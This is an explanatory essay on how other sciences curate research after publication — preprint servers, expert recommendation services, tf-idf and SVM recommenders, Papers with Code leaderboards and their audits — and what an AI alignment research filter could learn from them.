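# Post-publication curation in other sciences as a model for filtering AI alignment research

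## What curation after publication is, and what an alignment filter has to sort

Post-publication curation means selecting, ranking, assessing or certifying research that is already public. Scientific journals traditionally did this before publication, when an editor, in later years helped by outside referees, decided what to print. Today a researcher can post a paper on a public server without asking any journal. No one can read every paper, so somebody still has to work out which are worth reading, but this now happens after they are public. Biomedicine, mathematics, physics and machine learning have each built services to do this.

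AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. The field is young and small, and its researchers publish much of their work outside journals. Readers find this work through a loose collection of newsletters, forums and lists. Each of these is a filter, meaning a person, group or program that passes some papers on to readers and leaves out the rest. Anyone who wants to build or pay for a better filter can look at how earlier attempts in other sciences turned out.

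### Posting first, judging later

Routine peer review before publication is fairly recent. *Philosophical Transactions* dates from 1665, but *Nature* and *The Lancet* did not routinely consult outside referees until the 1970s, according to *Biomedical publishing* (Sever, 2023). Physicists were early to share papers outside journals. In 1991 Paul Ginsparg set up arXiv, a server for preprints, which are papers that authors post publicly before or without peer review. It received 337 papers that year and 180,677 in 2020, according to *Model(s) of the future?* (Thornton and Kroeker, 2022). Biologists got their own preprint server, bioRxiv, in 2013.

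The operators of these servers screen submissions for inappropriate material, which Sever likens to the filtering that journals did for their first few centuries. The operators do not assess whether a result is correct or important.

Cost explains a good part of the shift to publishing papers before judging them. Sever estimates that a preprint costs tens of dollars and a paper in a journal with rigorous review costs thousands, and most of the difference is people's time. At the *EMBO Journal*, editorial assessment, content checks and administration take more than 16 staff hours for every published paper, before production begins. Since distributing a paper costs so much less than judging it, there is little reason to delay distribution until the judging is done. Jonathan Tennant and colleagues call this "publish then filter" in *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations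 in peer review*.

Sever notes that more than 70% of preprints still reach a peer-reviewed journal, so for most of them a curation service adds a second opinion. A post on an alignment forum usually doesn't go on to peer review, so curation may be the only assessment it gets.

### What a repository leaves undone

Librarians and information scientists have a standard list of what a journal does, which goes back to a 1997 analysis by Hans Roosendaal and Peter Geurts. It has five functions:

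- Registration puts a date on a finding and so establishes who had it first.
- Certification establishes, through peer review, that the claim is valid.
- Awareness lets other researchers discover the work.
- Archiving preserves it.
- Reward gives the author citations and recognition, and with them jobs and grants.

Thornton and Kroeker hold that a preprint repository does all of these except certification. Van de Sompel, Payette and colleagues (2004) credited arXiv with certification but not reward. They cited its endorsement policy, under which a newcomer may need an established author to vouch for them. That policy checks the person more than the paper, so Thornton and Kroeker seem right not to count it. Van de Sompel and colleagues are more careful about reward. They observe that academic reward depends partly on citations and partly on the class of journal in which a paper appears, and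 a preprint can earn only the citations.

Both accounts overstate how well a repository provides awareness. A server announces every paper, but an announcement among 180,000 others in a year doesn't help a reader much. In practice, a repository provides no certification and little awareness, and curators try to fill both gaps.

Van de Sompel and colleagues pointed out that in print publishing, one publisher handled nearly every function except archiving, which was spread among libraries around the world that kept copies. Online, separate services can each handle a different function for the same paper. A repository might register it, one group might review it, and another might bring it to readers.

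### Four kinds of service

In an expert recommendation service, appointed researchers pick papers and explain, under their own names, why each is worth reading. The best-known example is Faculty Opinions, launched for biomedicine in 2002.

An overlay journal reviews and certifies papers hosted on a public repository, which does not certify them itself. Together, the journal and the repository do everything a traditional journal does.

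A journal club is a group that meets regularly to read and criticise papers. Medicine has a long tradition of them. They mainly benefit their members, though some clubs publish their conclusions.

An aggregator collects papers automatically and sorts, links or ranks them. Machine-learning researchers have used arXiv-sanity and Papers with Code for this. Once the software exists, an aggregator can cover far more papers than any panel of readers, but it analyzes each one much less deeply.

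### Alerting, certifying, and settling what mattered

People ask filters to do three rather different jobs, and a filter that suits one of them may be useless for another.

Alerting means telling readers, within days, that a paper exists and is probably worth their time. Mistakes do little harm, because a reader who follows a bad tip loses only an hour.

Certification is a public statement by a named body that a paper has met a stated standard. Reviewers must check the argument or the experiment, which takes weeks or months. A mistake does more harm, because other people will build on the result without rechecking it.

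A filter can also select the papers that turned out to matter, though nobody can identify them in the week they appear. One to five years later, other researchers have used a paper's method, extended it, or failed to reproduce it. A retrospective filter can use all of that evidence, but it can't help someone choose among this week's papers.

Journals combine these jobs in a single decision. By accepting a paper, a famous journal announces it, vouches for it and predicts its importance. Sever argues that biomedicine confuses trust, quality and impact as a result, and he wants separate signals that different bodies can issue at different times. The argument looks at least as strong for alignment. If an experiment concerns a language model that its developer will replace within the year, a six-month review takes up half the period in which readers most need the result. But skipping the review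 isn't a solution when other researchers may rely on the finding to judge whether a system is safe. An early alert and a later certificate can coexist, as long as readers don't confuse them.

### What the alignment literature consists of

Alignment researchers publish in at least four places, and a filter that watches only one will miss a lot.

Papers on arXiv are the easiest to collect because they come with titles, abstracts and dates in a uniform format. AI companies also publish reports and blog posts on their own sites. For example, Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, run the site Transformer Circuits. A former member of the team said that its web pages hold many results missing from the arXiv versions, and that its monthly updates are also worth having.

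Forum posts are the part of the alignment literature least like anything in other sciences. The Alignment Forum publishes posts by approved researchers and copies them to LessWrong, a more general forum open to anyone. Some of these posts are research papers in all but format, while others are arguments, early results or criticisms of someone else's plan. The last category is workshop papers, which researchers present at smaller meetings attached to the big machine-learning conferences, often while the work is still in progress.

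*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post by a former quantitative trader who was new to the field, shows how difficult it is to collect all this. The author started from about 350 papers, gathered roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database holds close to 4,000 papers. The author acknowledges that it under-represents blog posts and anything not on arXiv because the method follows citations. Readers quickly pointed out that it lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits and everything from Distill, an online journal known for interpretability work.

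The author also concluded that most of the papers were not substantive, and blamed academics who publish to build a reputation. This is one newcomer's judgment, and no second reader checked it. But if even a much milder version is true, most of an alignment filter's work would be excluding papers.

### How much arrives in a year

The most useful dated count comes from Arb Research, whose third annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025. The team searched arXiv for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability" in titles and abstracts. It added all papers by about 120 researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong posts on AI, and a year of Twitter. A language model did a first sort, and people then went through what remained by hand. From about 3,300 candidate links the team listed about 800. (Elsewhere in the same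 post the figures are about 700 out of more than 2,000, so nobody should trust them to better than a few hundred.)

That is about 15 listed items a week, out of about 60 candidates. Arb Research estimates that the field grows around 20% a year, which would mean roughly 950 listed items and 4,000 candidates in 2026.

The count depends heavily on how thoroughly one searches. The same team listed about 300 links in 2024. Growth of 20% would have taken that to 360, but the list came to 800. The team says that the field grew and that they searched harder. Judging by these figures, the harder search probably accounts for most of the increase.

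Arb Research deliberately left policy, strategy, misuse, security, AI rights and general tests of what models can do out of its count. It used only public material and mostly ignored chat servers. The team concedes that it tends to catch work that already looks like a paper and to miss early-stage ideas. The automated first sort also systematically missed some work. A commenter from the company AE Studio reported that the three outputs under the company's entry had correct links but invented titles, and that a critique listed there did not exist.

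For these reasons, 800 a year is better read as a minimum. The number of papers to screen is far larger. The Guardrail, a weekly digest of AI safety papers from arXiv, reported screening between 664 and 1,352 papers a week from mid-January to the end of March 2026. The average was about 880 a week, which would be some 46,000 over a full year. Most of those are presumably not alignment papers, but a filter still has to check each one.

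Alignment research is hard to filter because of its variety as well as its volume. Arb Research sorted the field into about 70 research agendas. Attacking current models to see how they fail has 57 listed outputs, while debate, in which AI systems argue so that a human judge can find the truth, has six. The team says it lacks specialist knowledge of almost all these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. It asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew, which a weekly filter could hardly do every time.

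### The filters readers use now

AISafety.com, a directory of AI safety resources, has a *Media channels* page, last updated in March 2026. Most of its entries explain AI risk to the public or follow policy. The list below includes the entries that help readers choose which research to read, along with some that the directory leaves out.

- The Alignment Forum restricts posting to approved researchers.
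- LessWrong has readers vote on posts, and its podcast narrates those that the site curates or that reach 125 points.
- *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) is a monthly selection by Johannes Gasteiger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, mainly of machine-learning papers.
- The ML Safety Newsletter, co-written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, rounds up research about every two months.
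- Daniel Paleka, a safety researcher, picks out recent papers and news on his blog and analyses them briefly.
- Import AI is a weekly summary of AI research in general by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.
- The AI X-risk Research Podcast interviews researchers about their own work.
- The AISafety.com Reading Group, a journal club, meets every fortnight to hear a summary of a recent paper or article and discuss it.
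- The Guardrail (2026) picks ten papers a week and scores them for significance, novelty and quality.
- Alignment Research Feed is an aggregator that puts laboratory papers, newsletters, blogs and podcasts into one personalised stream.
- Arb Research's review maps the field once a year, and its makers have talked about updating it continuously.

Nearly all of these filters alert readers to research, as the earlier Alignment Newsletter did, but they do almost no certification. The Alignment Forum approves authors rather than individual posts, and scoring a paper in a digest involves much less checking than working through a proof as a reviewer would. The Alignment Journal is one attempt to provide certification. Arb Research comes closest to establishing which work mattered, since it keeps a list of agendas that have become inactive.

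### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a filter selects papers. Precision is the share of the papers it picks that are wanted, and recall is the share of all the wanted papers that it picks.

Suppose 1,000 papers appear and 50 of them are worth reading. A filter picks 40, and 20 of those are worth reading. Its precision is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Its recall is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Picking 40 papers at random would find about two worth reading, for a precision of 5%, so the filter is about ten times as precise as random picking. It still misses 30 of the papers worth reading.

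Raising either precision or recall usually lowers the other. If the filter picked 100 papers and found 35 of the good ones, recall would rise to 70% and precision would fall to 35%. Which is better depends on the reader. Someone with an hour a week wants precision, while a specialist who must not miss a relevant result will accept many poor picks in exchange for higher recall. The format can also limit recall, since a digest with ten slots cannot exceed 25% in a week with 40 papers worth reading, even if every pick is good.

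Recall is harder to check than precision. Readers see every paper a curator picks and can complain about bad choices, but the papers a curator misses are among those nobody read. In the example, the 30 missed papers are scattered among 960 rejects, so a curator who read 100 rejects at random would expect to find about three of them. This is tedious, and the sample is too small for a firm estimate, but a filter's recall is unknown without some check of this kind.

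## Collecting and ranking new papers by machine

Papers have to be found before they can be filtered, and finding them with a program takes far less work than searching by hand. Andrej Karpathy, a machine-learning researcher, wrote arxiv-sanity to help others in his field keep up with the many papers on arXiv. Its users could search for papers, sort them by similarity, see which were recent or popular, and get recommendations. In 2021 he rewrote it from scratch as arxiv-sanity-lite, which he considers much better. Its method is simple enough to work through by hand, and later recommenders have kept the basic approach but replaced some components.

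### Fetching the papers

The instructions that Karpathy (2021) published with the code describe a short chain of programs. One checks arXiv for new papers at regular intervals. If it finds any, a second program converts the abstracts into numbers. A third runs a website where users attach their own tags to papers that interest them. For each tag, the site ranks new papers by how well they match. Users can also get the recommendations by daily email.

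Karpathy ran all this for about 30,000 papers on a rented server that cost $5 a month. The Guardrail screens that many papers for its AI safety digest in roughly eight months, so computing costs should not stop anyone from building an alignment filter.

Coverage is a bigger worry. One running copy of the site, which credits Karpathy, only has papers since early 2021, from six of arXiv's computer-science categories (vision, machine learning, language, artificial intelligence, neural computing and robotics). Someone using it to follow alignment would miss any paper filed only under computer security, where some research on attacking language models is filed.

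### Turning an abstract into numbers

To compare abstracts, the program represents each one as a list of numbers, with one entry for every word in its vocabulary. Each entry is the word's tf-idf weight, which is short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. The textbook formula is:

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times word t occurs in abstract d, N is the number of abstracts in the collection, and df(t) is the number of abstracts that contain t. The logarithm gives rare words a high weight and common words a low one.

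Suppose that 10 of 1,000 abstracts contain the word "sycophancy", which means an AI model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, and 900 contain the word "model". "Sycophancy" gets a weight of ln(1,000/10) = 4.6, and "model" gets ln(1,000/900) = 0.1. An abstract that uses "sycophancy" three times and "model" five times scores 3 × 4.6 = 13.8 for "sycophancy" and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for "model". The higher score identifies sycophancy as the paper's topic, even though "model" occurs more often.

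Arxiv-sanity used the Python library scikit-learn, whose *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.TfidfTransformer* by default replaces the logarithm above with ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)) + 1. The 1s inside the brackets prevent division by zero, and the 1 at the end keeps a word that occurs in every abstract from getting a weight of zero. With this formula, the two words in the example would get weights of 5.5 and 1.1 per occurrence.

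The library also scales each list so that the squares of its entries add up to 1, which stops abstracts from scoring higher just because they are longer. If the example abstract contained only those two words, its entries would be 0.95 for "sycophancy" and 0.32 for "model". The textbook formula with the same scaling would give "model" only 0.04. Common words therefore count for more in the library than in the textbook formula, unless the developer removes them beforehand.

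A list of this kind ignores word order. If the vocabulary consists of single words, "weak models supervise strong models" and "strong models supervise weak models" get identical numbers. The list also has separate, unconnected entries for synonyms such as "sycophancy" and "flattery".

### From tags to a ranking

For each tag, arxiv-sanity-lite trains a linear support vector machine, or SVM, which is a method for separating two groups of examples. The papers with the tag form one group and the other papers form the second. Training produces a weight for every word, collected in a list w, and a constant b. The score of a paper with tf-idf list x is then:

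score(x) = w · x + b

The dot means multiplying each word's weight by its entry in the paper's list, then adding up the results. Training chooses w and b to make the following quantity as small as possible:

½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))

The label yᵢ is +1 for a tagged paper and −1 for any other. A tagged paper adds nothing to the sum if its score is at least +1, and an untagged paper adds nothing if its score is −1 or lower. Every other paper adds a penalty that grows with the distance between its score and its label. The first term keeps the weights small, so that the ranking doesn't depend too heavily on a word that happened to occur in one or two tagged papers. The constant C sets the balance between the two terms.

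Suppose a reader has tagged several papers on sycophancy, and training has produced weights of 1.8 for "sycophancy", 0.6 for "feedback" and −0.9 for "image", with b = −0.4. A new paper, A, has entries of 0.8 for "sycophancy" and 0.6 for "feedback", so its score is 1.44 + 0.36 − 0.4 = 1.40. Another new paper, B, has entries of 0.6 for "feedback" and 0.8 for "image", so its score is 0.36 − 0.72 − 0.4 = −0.76. Paper A goes near the top of the reader's list and paper B goes far down.

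The untagged group includes some papers the reader would like, because the reader has never looked at most of it. This does limited damage, since only a tiny share of the collection would interest any one person. Covid-Sanity, a similar tool for research on COVID-19, took the approach to its limit by training a classifier on a single abstract of interest against an enormous number of others, then using it to find similar papers (He, 2020). The evidence that it worked was thin, consisting of favourable comments from users and more than 100 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub within a day.

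### Why a high score says little about quality

This procedure does not check a paper's quality. Suppose paper C repeats paper A's experiment but contains a serious error, such as testing the model on examples from its training data. If paper C's abstract uses the same words in the same proportions as paper A's, it also scores 1.40. A careful critique of paper A would probably score about as high, since it has to use much of the same vocabulary.

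A reader could tag only papers they consider good. Training would then give weight to the words that separate those papers from the rest, and in a short abstract these are mostly words about the topic. Sample sizes, controls and the strength of the argument are in the body of the paper, which the program never uses.

The ranking also favours research that resembles what the reader already knows. Many alignment researchers now use "scheming" instead of "deceptive alignment" for an AI system that pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. A classifier trained on papers with the older phrase doesn't rank a paper higher for using the newer word. It can still find some of these papers through the rest of their vocabulary, but it will give a low rank to an abstract that introduces an unfamiliar idea in unfamiliar words. A researcher may gain more from that paper than from another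 variation on a familiar idea.

Similarity is still useful for alerting. Someone who works on sycophancy wants to hear about most new papers on it, including some of the weak ones. But it would be a mistake to present the top of such a list as the best research of the week.

### Recommenders since arxiv-sanity

Much of the later work replaces tf-idf with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share few words. Silva, for example, rebuilt arxiv-sanity-lite around embeddings. His version adjusts the user's profile based on which papers they like and dislike, then ranks new papers by how close they are to that profile.

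*Scholar Inbox* (Flicke, Angrabeit and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system in much more detail, a free service from the University of Tübingen. The service collects papers from arXiv, several other preprint servers and conference proceedings, and computes an embedding from each title and abstract. For each user it trains a logistic regression, which is another way of finding a weight for each number in the embedding. Users give papers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and every rating changes their future rankings.

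The average user has given only 78 positive ratings. To supply negative examples, the service adds 5,000 random papers that the user has not rated and treats them as unwanted. By default, the unwanted papers together carry five times the weight of the liked ones, and each explicit thumbs-down counts four times as much as a random paper.

These settings determine how selective the recommender is. When Flicke and colleagues gave the unwanted papers only as much total weight as the liked ones, the system recognised 94% of the papers that users liked but rejected only 55% of those they disliked. A developer can adjust this trade-off between precision and recall by changing one number.

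New users have not yet rated any papers, which developers call the cold start problem. Scholar Inbox lets them begin with their own publications, those of an author in their area, or papers they pick from a map of science. It then asks them to rate more papers, favouring those it would recommend and those near the cutoff. Rating a paper near the cutoff improves the ranking more than giving a thumbs-up to an obvious match.

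Flicke and colleagues tested tf-idf against embeddings on their users' ratings, and the older method held up surprisingly well:

| Test | tf-idf, 10,000 entries | Best embedding, 256 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a liked paper above random ones (nDCG) | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| Ranking liked papers above disliked ones (AUC) | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| Classifying liked and disliked papers (balanced accuracy) | 75.7 | 78.3 |

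All three scores have a maximum of 100. The AUC figure is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen liked paper scores above a randomly chosen disliked one. Tf-idf was better at finding a liked paper among random papers, most of which would be on other topics, while embeddings were better at telling liked papers from ones the user had explicitly rejected. Flicke and colleagues chose embeddings because they trust explicit ratings more than random papers. The gaps were two or three points, so someone building an alignment filter could reasonably start with tf-idf and put the saved effort into collecting documents.

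The service also surveyed 1,233 users, who rated its usability, their satisfaction and the quality of its recommendations from 1 to 5. Flicke and colleagues call the response extremely positive. The most common complaint was that users could not keep separate profiles for separate interests, which arxiv-sanity-lite's tags do allow. About 8,000 of the 23,000 registered users had been active on the site in the previous 30 days. These are good signs for a free service, but people who found it useless had probably left before the survey. Neither the survey nor the tests measured whether users missed fewer important papers than they would have without it.

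Feeds on Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research, also rank papers by their similarity to those a reader has saved. On the Daily Papers page of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, readers vote papers up. Votes can reflect a judgement of quality, but they also depend on who has seen the paper and who has promoted it.

In 2026 some programmers replaced the classifier with a language model. Aparture, by the GitHub user joshspeagle, filters each day's arXiv papers against a plain English description of the reader's interests and writes one briefing. Li's arXivClaw can use a small language model to score the latest 500 arXiv papers every weekday for free, which Li estimates covers about three arXiv categories. A written description helps with the cold start problem and is much easier for a reader to edit than a list of word weights. But a tool that only checks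 whether a paper matches the description still measures only relevance.

### How Papers with Code stored results

Papers with Code linked papers to the software behind them and collected their results in leaderboards, tables that rank methods by their score on the same test. Someone who wanted the best system for recognising objects in photographs could check the leaderboard instead of reading dozens of papers with competing claims.

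Every result had a task, a dataset, a metric and a score. For instance, one paper from 2018 reports a result for named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The dataset is CoNLL-2003 English, a standard collection of news articles. The metric is F1, which combines precision and recall, and the score is 91.64. Results with the same task, dataset and metric belong in the same table, ranked by score.

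The site's volunteers built thousands of these tables, of which Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) downloaded 7,539 for *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*. Any registered user could add, change or delete a result, with little review. This let the site cover far more than a paid staff could have, but its accuracy depended on whether somebody who knew the paper happened to check the entry.

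### What audits of the tables found

Zhao and colleagues found 1,045 leaderboards on the web for foundation models, which they define as machine-learning models with at least a billion parameters. Papers with Code hosted 566 of them. The researchers also looked for recurring faults in how people run leaderboards, which they call "smells", and reported them to the operators. They confirmed 476 cases, including undefined metrics, dead links and scores that did not match their source.

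All but two of the cases behind that figure came from GitHub and Hugging Face, so it is not an error rate for Papers with Code. The examples from Papers with Code do show the kinds of errors that light review can miss. One table listed HumanEval, a test of writing computer programs, under image classification. Another contained the same result twice. Eighty tables had no results, including one for question answering on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

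Open editing also made tables easy to correct. Zhao and colleagues fixed 45 Papers with Code tables themselves, whereas on the other platforms they usually had to persuade an operator to act. All 566 Papers with Code tables linked to a paper, code or website for the models they ranked, compared with 81% of leaderboards overall. But nearly all of them lacked information about who maintained them or how they had changed, which made the site less accountable.

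Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Performance Tracking* that many community-built tables are incomplete and that some are wrong. Their detailed example from Papers with Code is the 2018 paper mentioned above, which reports six main results. Its entry on the site lacked the results for German, Spanish and Dutch, and listed a fourth result under the wrong dataset. This one paper may be an unusually bad case.

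To get a reliable standard, Şahinuç and colleagues built 27 complete leaderboards by hand from 43 papers on language processing, and named the dataset SciLead. They chose the papers through NLP-progress, an older community list, so SciLead does not measure how accurate Papers with Code was. It is mainly useful for testing whether a language model can do the volunteers' work.

In 2024 the best model Şahinuç and colleagues tested, GPT-4 Turbo, got the task, dataset, metric and score all right for only about 55% of results, even when given a list of permitted names for the first three. It found 91% of the tasks but only 68% of the scores. The researchers examined 58 faulty scores from the five papers on which the model did worst. In 19 cases it had taken a number from the wrong place in the paper's tables, in 18 it had confused the main results with the appendix, and in 21 it had missed the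 result. A reader skimming the model's finished table would struggle to spot a number taken from the wrong place, since it is a real number from the right paper.

*METALEAD* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) recorded every result in the same 43 papers instead of only the best, which raised the total from 295 to 3,568. More than half of these, 1,919, were baselines, meaning results from existing methods run for comparison. Another 840 came from variations on the proposed methods, including versions that did worse. An ordinary leaderboard leaves all of this out, so it can't show when an older method that needs little compute scored within a point of the winner.

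Timmer and colleagues also recorded training data separately from test data. If two systems get the same score on a test but only one trained on similar text, the other's result is more impressive. Their human annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a result was a baseline, a proposed method or a variation, so the extra detail did not make the records unreliable.

Language models were less successful at rebuilding the richer records. Given the permitted names, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reconstructed 49% of the leaderboards. Without the names, the best result was 25%, from OpenAI's o4-mini. Finding numbers was no longer the main difficulty. With the permitted names, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 99% of the individual scores, but it had more trouble matching each score to the correct task, datasets, metric and type of experiment.

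Some of the failures were only differences in naming, such as adding "(test)" to the name of a dataset. The models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones should do better. Anyone planning to automate such a table should still test the system on complete records, because it can score high on each part separately and low on the combination.

### The 2026 relaunch

Meta, which had bought Papers with Code, closed the site in 2025. In May 2026 Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, launched a new version that replaces most of the volunteer labour with AI agents. He wrote on the forum Hacker News that agents read the papers and generate the leaderboards, and added, "for now I'm the one verifying results".

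A week after the launch, Niels Rogge (2026) reported in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that the collection held about 3,000 results. If checking one result against its paper takes two minutes, checking them all takes 100 hours. Rogge kept the job manageable by starting with prominent papers he already knew were among the best on their tests. This was sensible for a launch, but it means that a person selected the papers before the agents started. As the site grows, he will need more people to check results or will have to check only a sample. He did not publish an error rate with the launch, so users cannot yet tell how much checking the agents' work needs.

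Some of the changes improve on the original for any field that publishes outside journals. Users can submit a blog post or a GitHub repository as well as a preprint, and AI adds the subject tags, links and results. A leaderboard can show several metrics together, such as a speech recogniser's accuracy and speed. A banner on a paper's page points to its predecessor or successor, which helps readers who land on an outdated version.

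By default, the site orders its trending papers by how quickly their code is gaining stars on GitHub. This is a reasonable sign that programmers find something useful, but it would be a poor signal for alignment, where an important argument may have no code.

### What an alignment filter would need to change

Forum posts and laboratory blogs need their own collection methods. One program can fetch everything from arXiv, but each company blog has its own layout, and a program that reads it can stop working when the company redesigns the site. The failure is easy to overlook because the filter shows nothing new from that source, so the operator should set an alert for any source that has yielded nothing new for longer than usual. A submission form like Rogge's would catch some of what the programs miss, though it favours authors who are keen to promote their own work.

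The same research often appears in several places. A team may post a paper on arXiv, a summary on its company's blog and a discussion on both the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. The filter should combine these into one entry with several links. Otherwise a single result will appear on the list four times, and any count of the work on a topic will be too high.

Forum posts also complicate word weighting. Most have no abstract, so the developer has to use the opening paragraphs, the full text or a machine-written summary. The weights also depend on the choice of collection, because tf-idf measures how rare a word is among the collected documents. Suppose "oversight" occurs in 30 of 10,000 general machine-learning abstracts. Its weight is then ln(10,000/30) = 5.8. If it occurs in 400 of 1,000 alignment documents, its weight in that collection is only ln(1,000/400) = 0.9. The general collection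 is better for deciding whether a document concerns alignment, and the specialist one is better for telling alignment topics apart, so a filter could screen documents with the first and sort what remains with the second.

A new filter could start with the roughly 800 outputs in Arb Research's 2025 review as training examples. New readers would then get recommendations without first having to rate papers, but the filter would copy the review's gaps and proportions. A single classifier would have far more examples of attacks on current models than of debate. Training a separate classifier for each research agenda, as arxiv-sanity-lite does for each tag, would stop the large agendas from crowding out the small ones. Debate would still have only six examples, so the editors would have to add more by hand. Asking them to rate borderline papers, as Scholar Inbox does with its users, would help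 by directing their ratings to the papers whose classification is least certain.

Leaderboards transfer less well to alignment research. Some alignment work does produce a score that fits the four-part record, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. But that score depends on the version of the model tested, how many attempts an attacker was allowed, and who or what judged the answers. A table without those details would rank results that are not comparable. It can also be unclear whether a higher score is better, because a high attack success rate is a good result in a paper about an attack but a bad one in a paper about a defence.

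Many alignment claims have no score. A post may argue that a training method would fail on more capable systems, or an interpretability paper may propose an explanation for what part of a model does. Ranking either on a leaderboard would mean inventing a number. For such claims, a filter could record a one-sentence summary, the system the researchers tested (if any), the kind of evidence, and links to code, replications and published criticism. It should also include failed attempts, as Timmer and colleagues did, because researchers choosing what to try next need to know what has already failed.

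## Having experts choose papers, and checking their choices

Faculty Opinions relied on thousands of senior biologists and doctors to judge the quality of papers, which a word-matching program can't do. F1000, the company behind the service, later gave its records to outside researchers, who measured how much of the literature the experts covered, how often they agreed, and whether other scientists went on to use the papers the experts chose.

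### How the service picked papers

Scientists decided who joined the service. F1000 ran the site but had no say over appointments or picks. *The Effects of Research Level and Article Type* (Du, Tang and Wu, 2015) describes a hierarchy in which an advisory board helped to select the heads of each subject. These heads divided their subject into sections and helped to nominate section heads, who chose members to follow each topic. By 2013 there were more than 5,000 members. *Faculty Opinions*, a later listing of the service by ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes preprints in biology, gives about 8,000, all associate professors or above.

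Tracz (2015), F1000's founder, says in *The five deadly sins of science publishing* that it asked its members to pick out interesting papers they came across in their daily work. The papers could be from any journal and of any age. The database did not record papers that members read but did not choose.

For each pick, the member graded the paper "good", "very good" or "exceptional" and wrote a short signed comment on why it mattered. Members also attached labels such as "new finding", "confirmation" or "refutation", and had to declare any conflict of interest. F1000 counted the grades as one, two or three points and ranked papers by their total. A paper that many members happened to read could therefore outrank a better one that only one member had seen.

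F1000 had no negative grade. Bornmann (2014), in *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review*, reports that F1000 polled its members about publishing critical evaluations, and that they felt this would damage a service designed to find the best research. A recommendation could contain criticism as long as its overall tone was positive. Members could also publish a dissent from a colleague's recommendation, but they rarely did. Waltman and Costas (2013), in *F1000 recommendations as a new data source for research evaluation*, counted 182 dissents among 132,844 records, or about one in 730.

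When a paper had no recommendation, readers couldn't tell whether the members had disliked it or never seen it. This would be a bigger problem for alignment, because someone about to rely on a paper's safety claim would want to know if three experts had read the paper and found the claim unconvincing.

### What the members covered

Waltman and Costas analysed all 132,662 recommendations that members had made by January 2013. The recommendations covered 102,360 papers, and members had picked about 2% of the biomedical literature. Of the grades, 59% were "good", 35% "very good" and 7% "exceptional". Most of the papers (81%) had only one recommendation.

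The members made more than half of their recommendations in the month a paper appeared or the month after, and over 90% within six months. Some came before the official publication date. Members often told F1000 that they found papers while refereeing for journals, which would help explain the speed. Such early recommendations are very good for alerting readers, but a signed comment written so soon can't draw on any attempt to reproduce the result.

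Coverage varied widely between fields. From 2006 to 2009, members picked 6.9% of papers in developmental biology and 6.4% in anaesthesiology, but 1.3% in oncology and 0.5% in surgery. The share of outstanding papers was probably not five times higher in anaesthesiology than in oncology. Du and colleagues list 886 members for anaesthesiology and pain management and 411 for oncology, a much larger field, so at least part of the difference came from recruitment.

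An alignment panel could easily end up with the same problem if its founders recruit people they know. Five interpretability researchers who read what interests them will probably pick many interpretability papers. The organisers should compare the panel's picks with the number of candidate papers in each research area, and recruit experts in areas where the panel picks an unusually low share.

### Testing the picks against citations

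To see how often the recommended papers were cited, Waltman and Costas counted the citations that each of 1.7 million papers from 2006 to 2009 received in its year of publication and the next two years. Members had recommended 38,327 of these papers. For each paper, the researchers also calculated the average number of citations for papers in the same journal.

| Highest grade | Papers | Average citations | Journal average |
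|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 1,669,304 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Good | 22,862 | 20.7 | 17.4 |
| Very good | 12,838 | 37.6 | 27.9 |
| Exceptional | 2,627 | 68.6 | 44.6 |

Other scientists cited the members' picks far more than the rest, and citations rose with the grade. But the members also favoured papers from highly cited journals, so a reader could have found many of the same papers by following those journals.

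Waltman and Costas compared the two methods by how strongly each correlated with a paper's citations, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). The correlation was about 0.26 for the number of recommendations and 0.52 for the journal average. Using both together gave 0.53, so the recommendations added almost nothing to the journal average as a predictor of future citations.

Correlation is a harsh test for a service that leaves out 98% of papers. It may be fairer to ask how well the members found the most cited 1%, which were papers with at least 58 citations. They had not recommended 73.7% of these. From that figure one can work out both recall and precision:

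- One percent of 1,707,631 papers is about 17,000.
- Members picked 26.3% of those, or about 4,500, so recall was 26%.
- Those 4,500 were among 38,327 picks, so precision was about 12%.

Picking at random would give a precision of 1%, so the members did about twelve times better than chance. They still missed roughly 12,500 of the top papers. They made more than twice as many picks as there were top papers, so the size of the list doesn't explain the misses.

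F1000 suggested that its members might do better outside the famous journals. Waltman and Costas tested this by removing every journal averaging more than 50 citations, such as *Nature* and *Cell*, and the results got worse. They also compared papers only with others on the same narrow topic, expecting an improvement, but recall fell to 20%. They attribute this to members being most active in fields such as cell biology, where researchers cite more.

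The journal average has an advantage in these tests because a well-known journal attracts citations to whatever it prints. *The Assessment of Science* (Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki, 2013) cites a study of 4,532 papers that each appeared in two journals. On average, the two journals differed 2.4-fold in impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers, and the two copies of each paper differed 1.9-fold in citations. A journal's average can therefore predict citations well even if its editors are poor judges.

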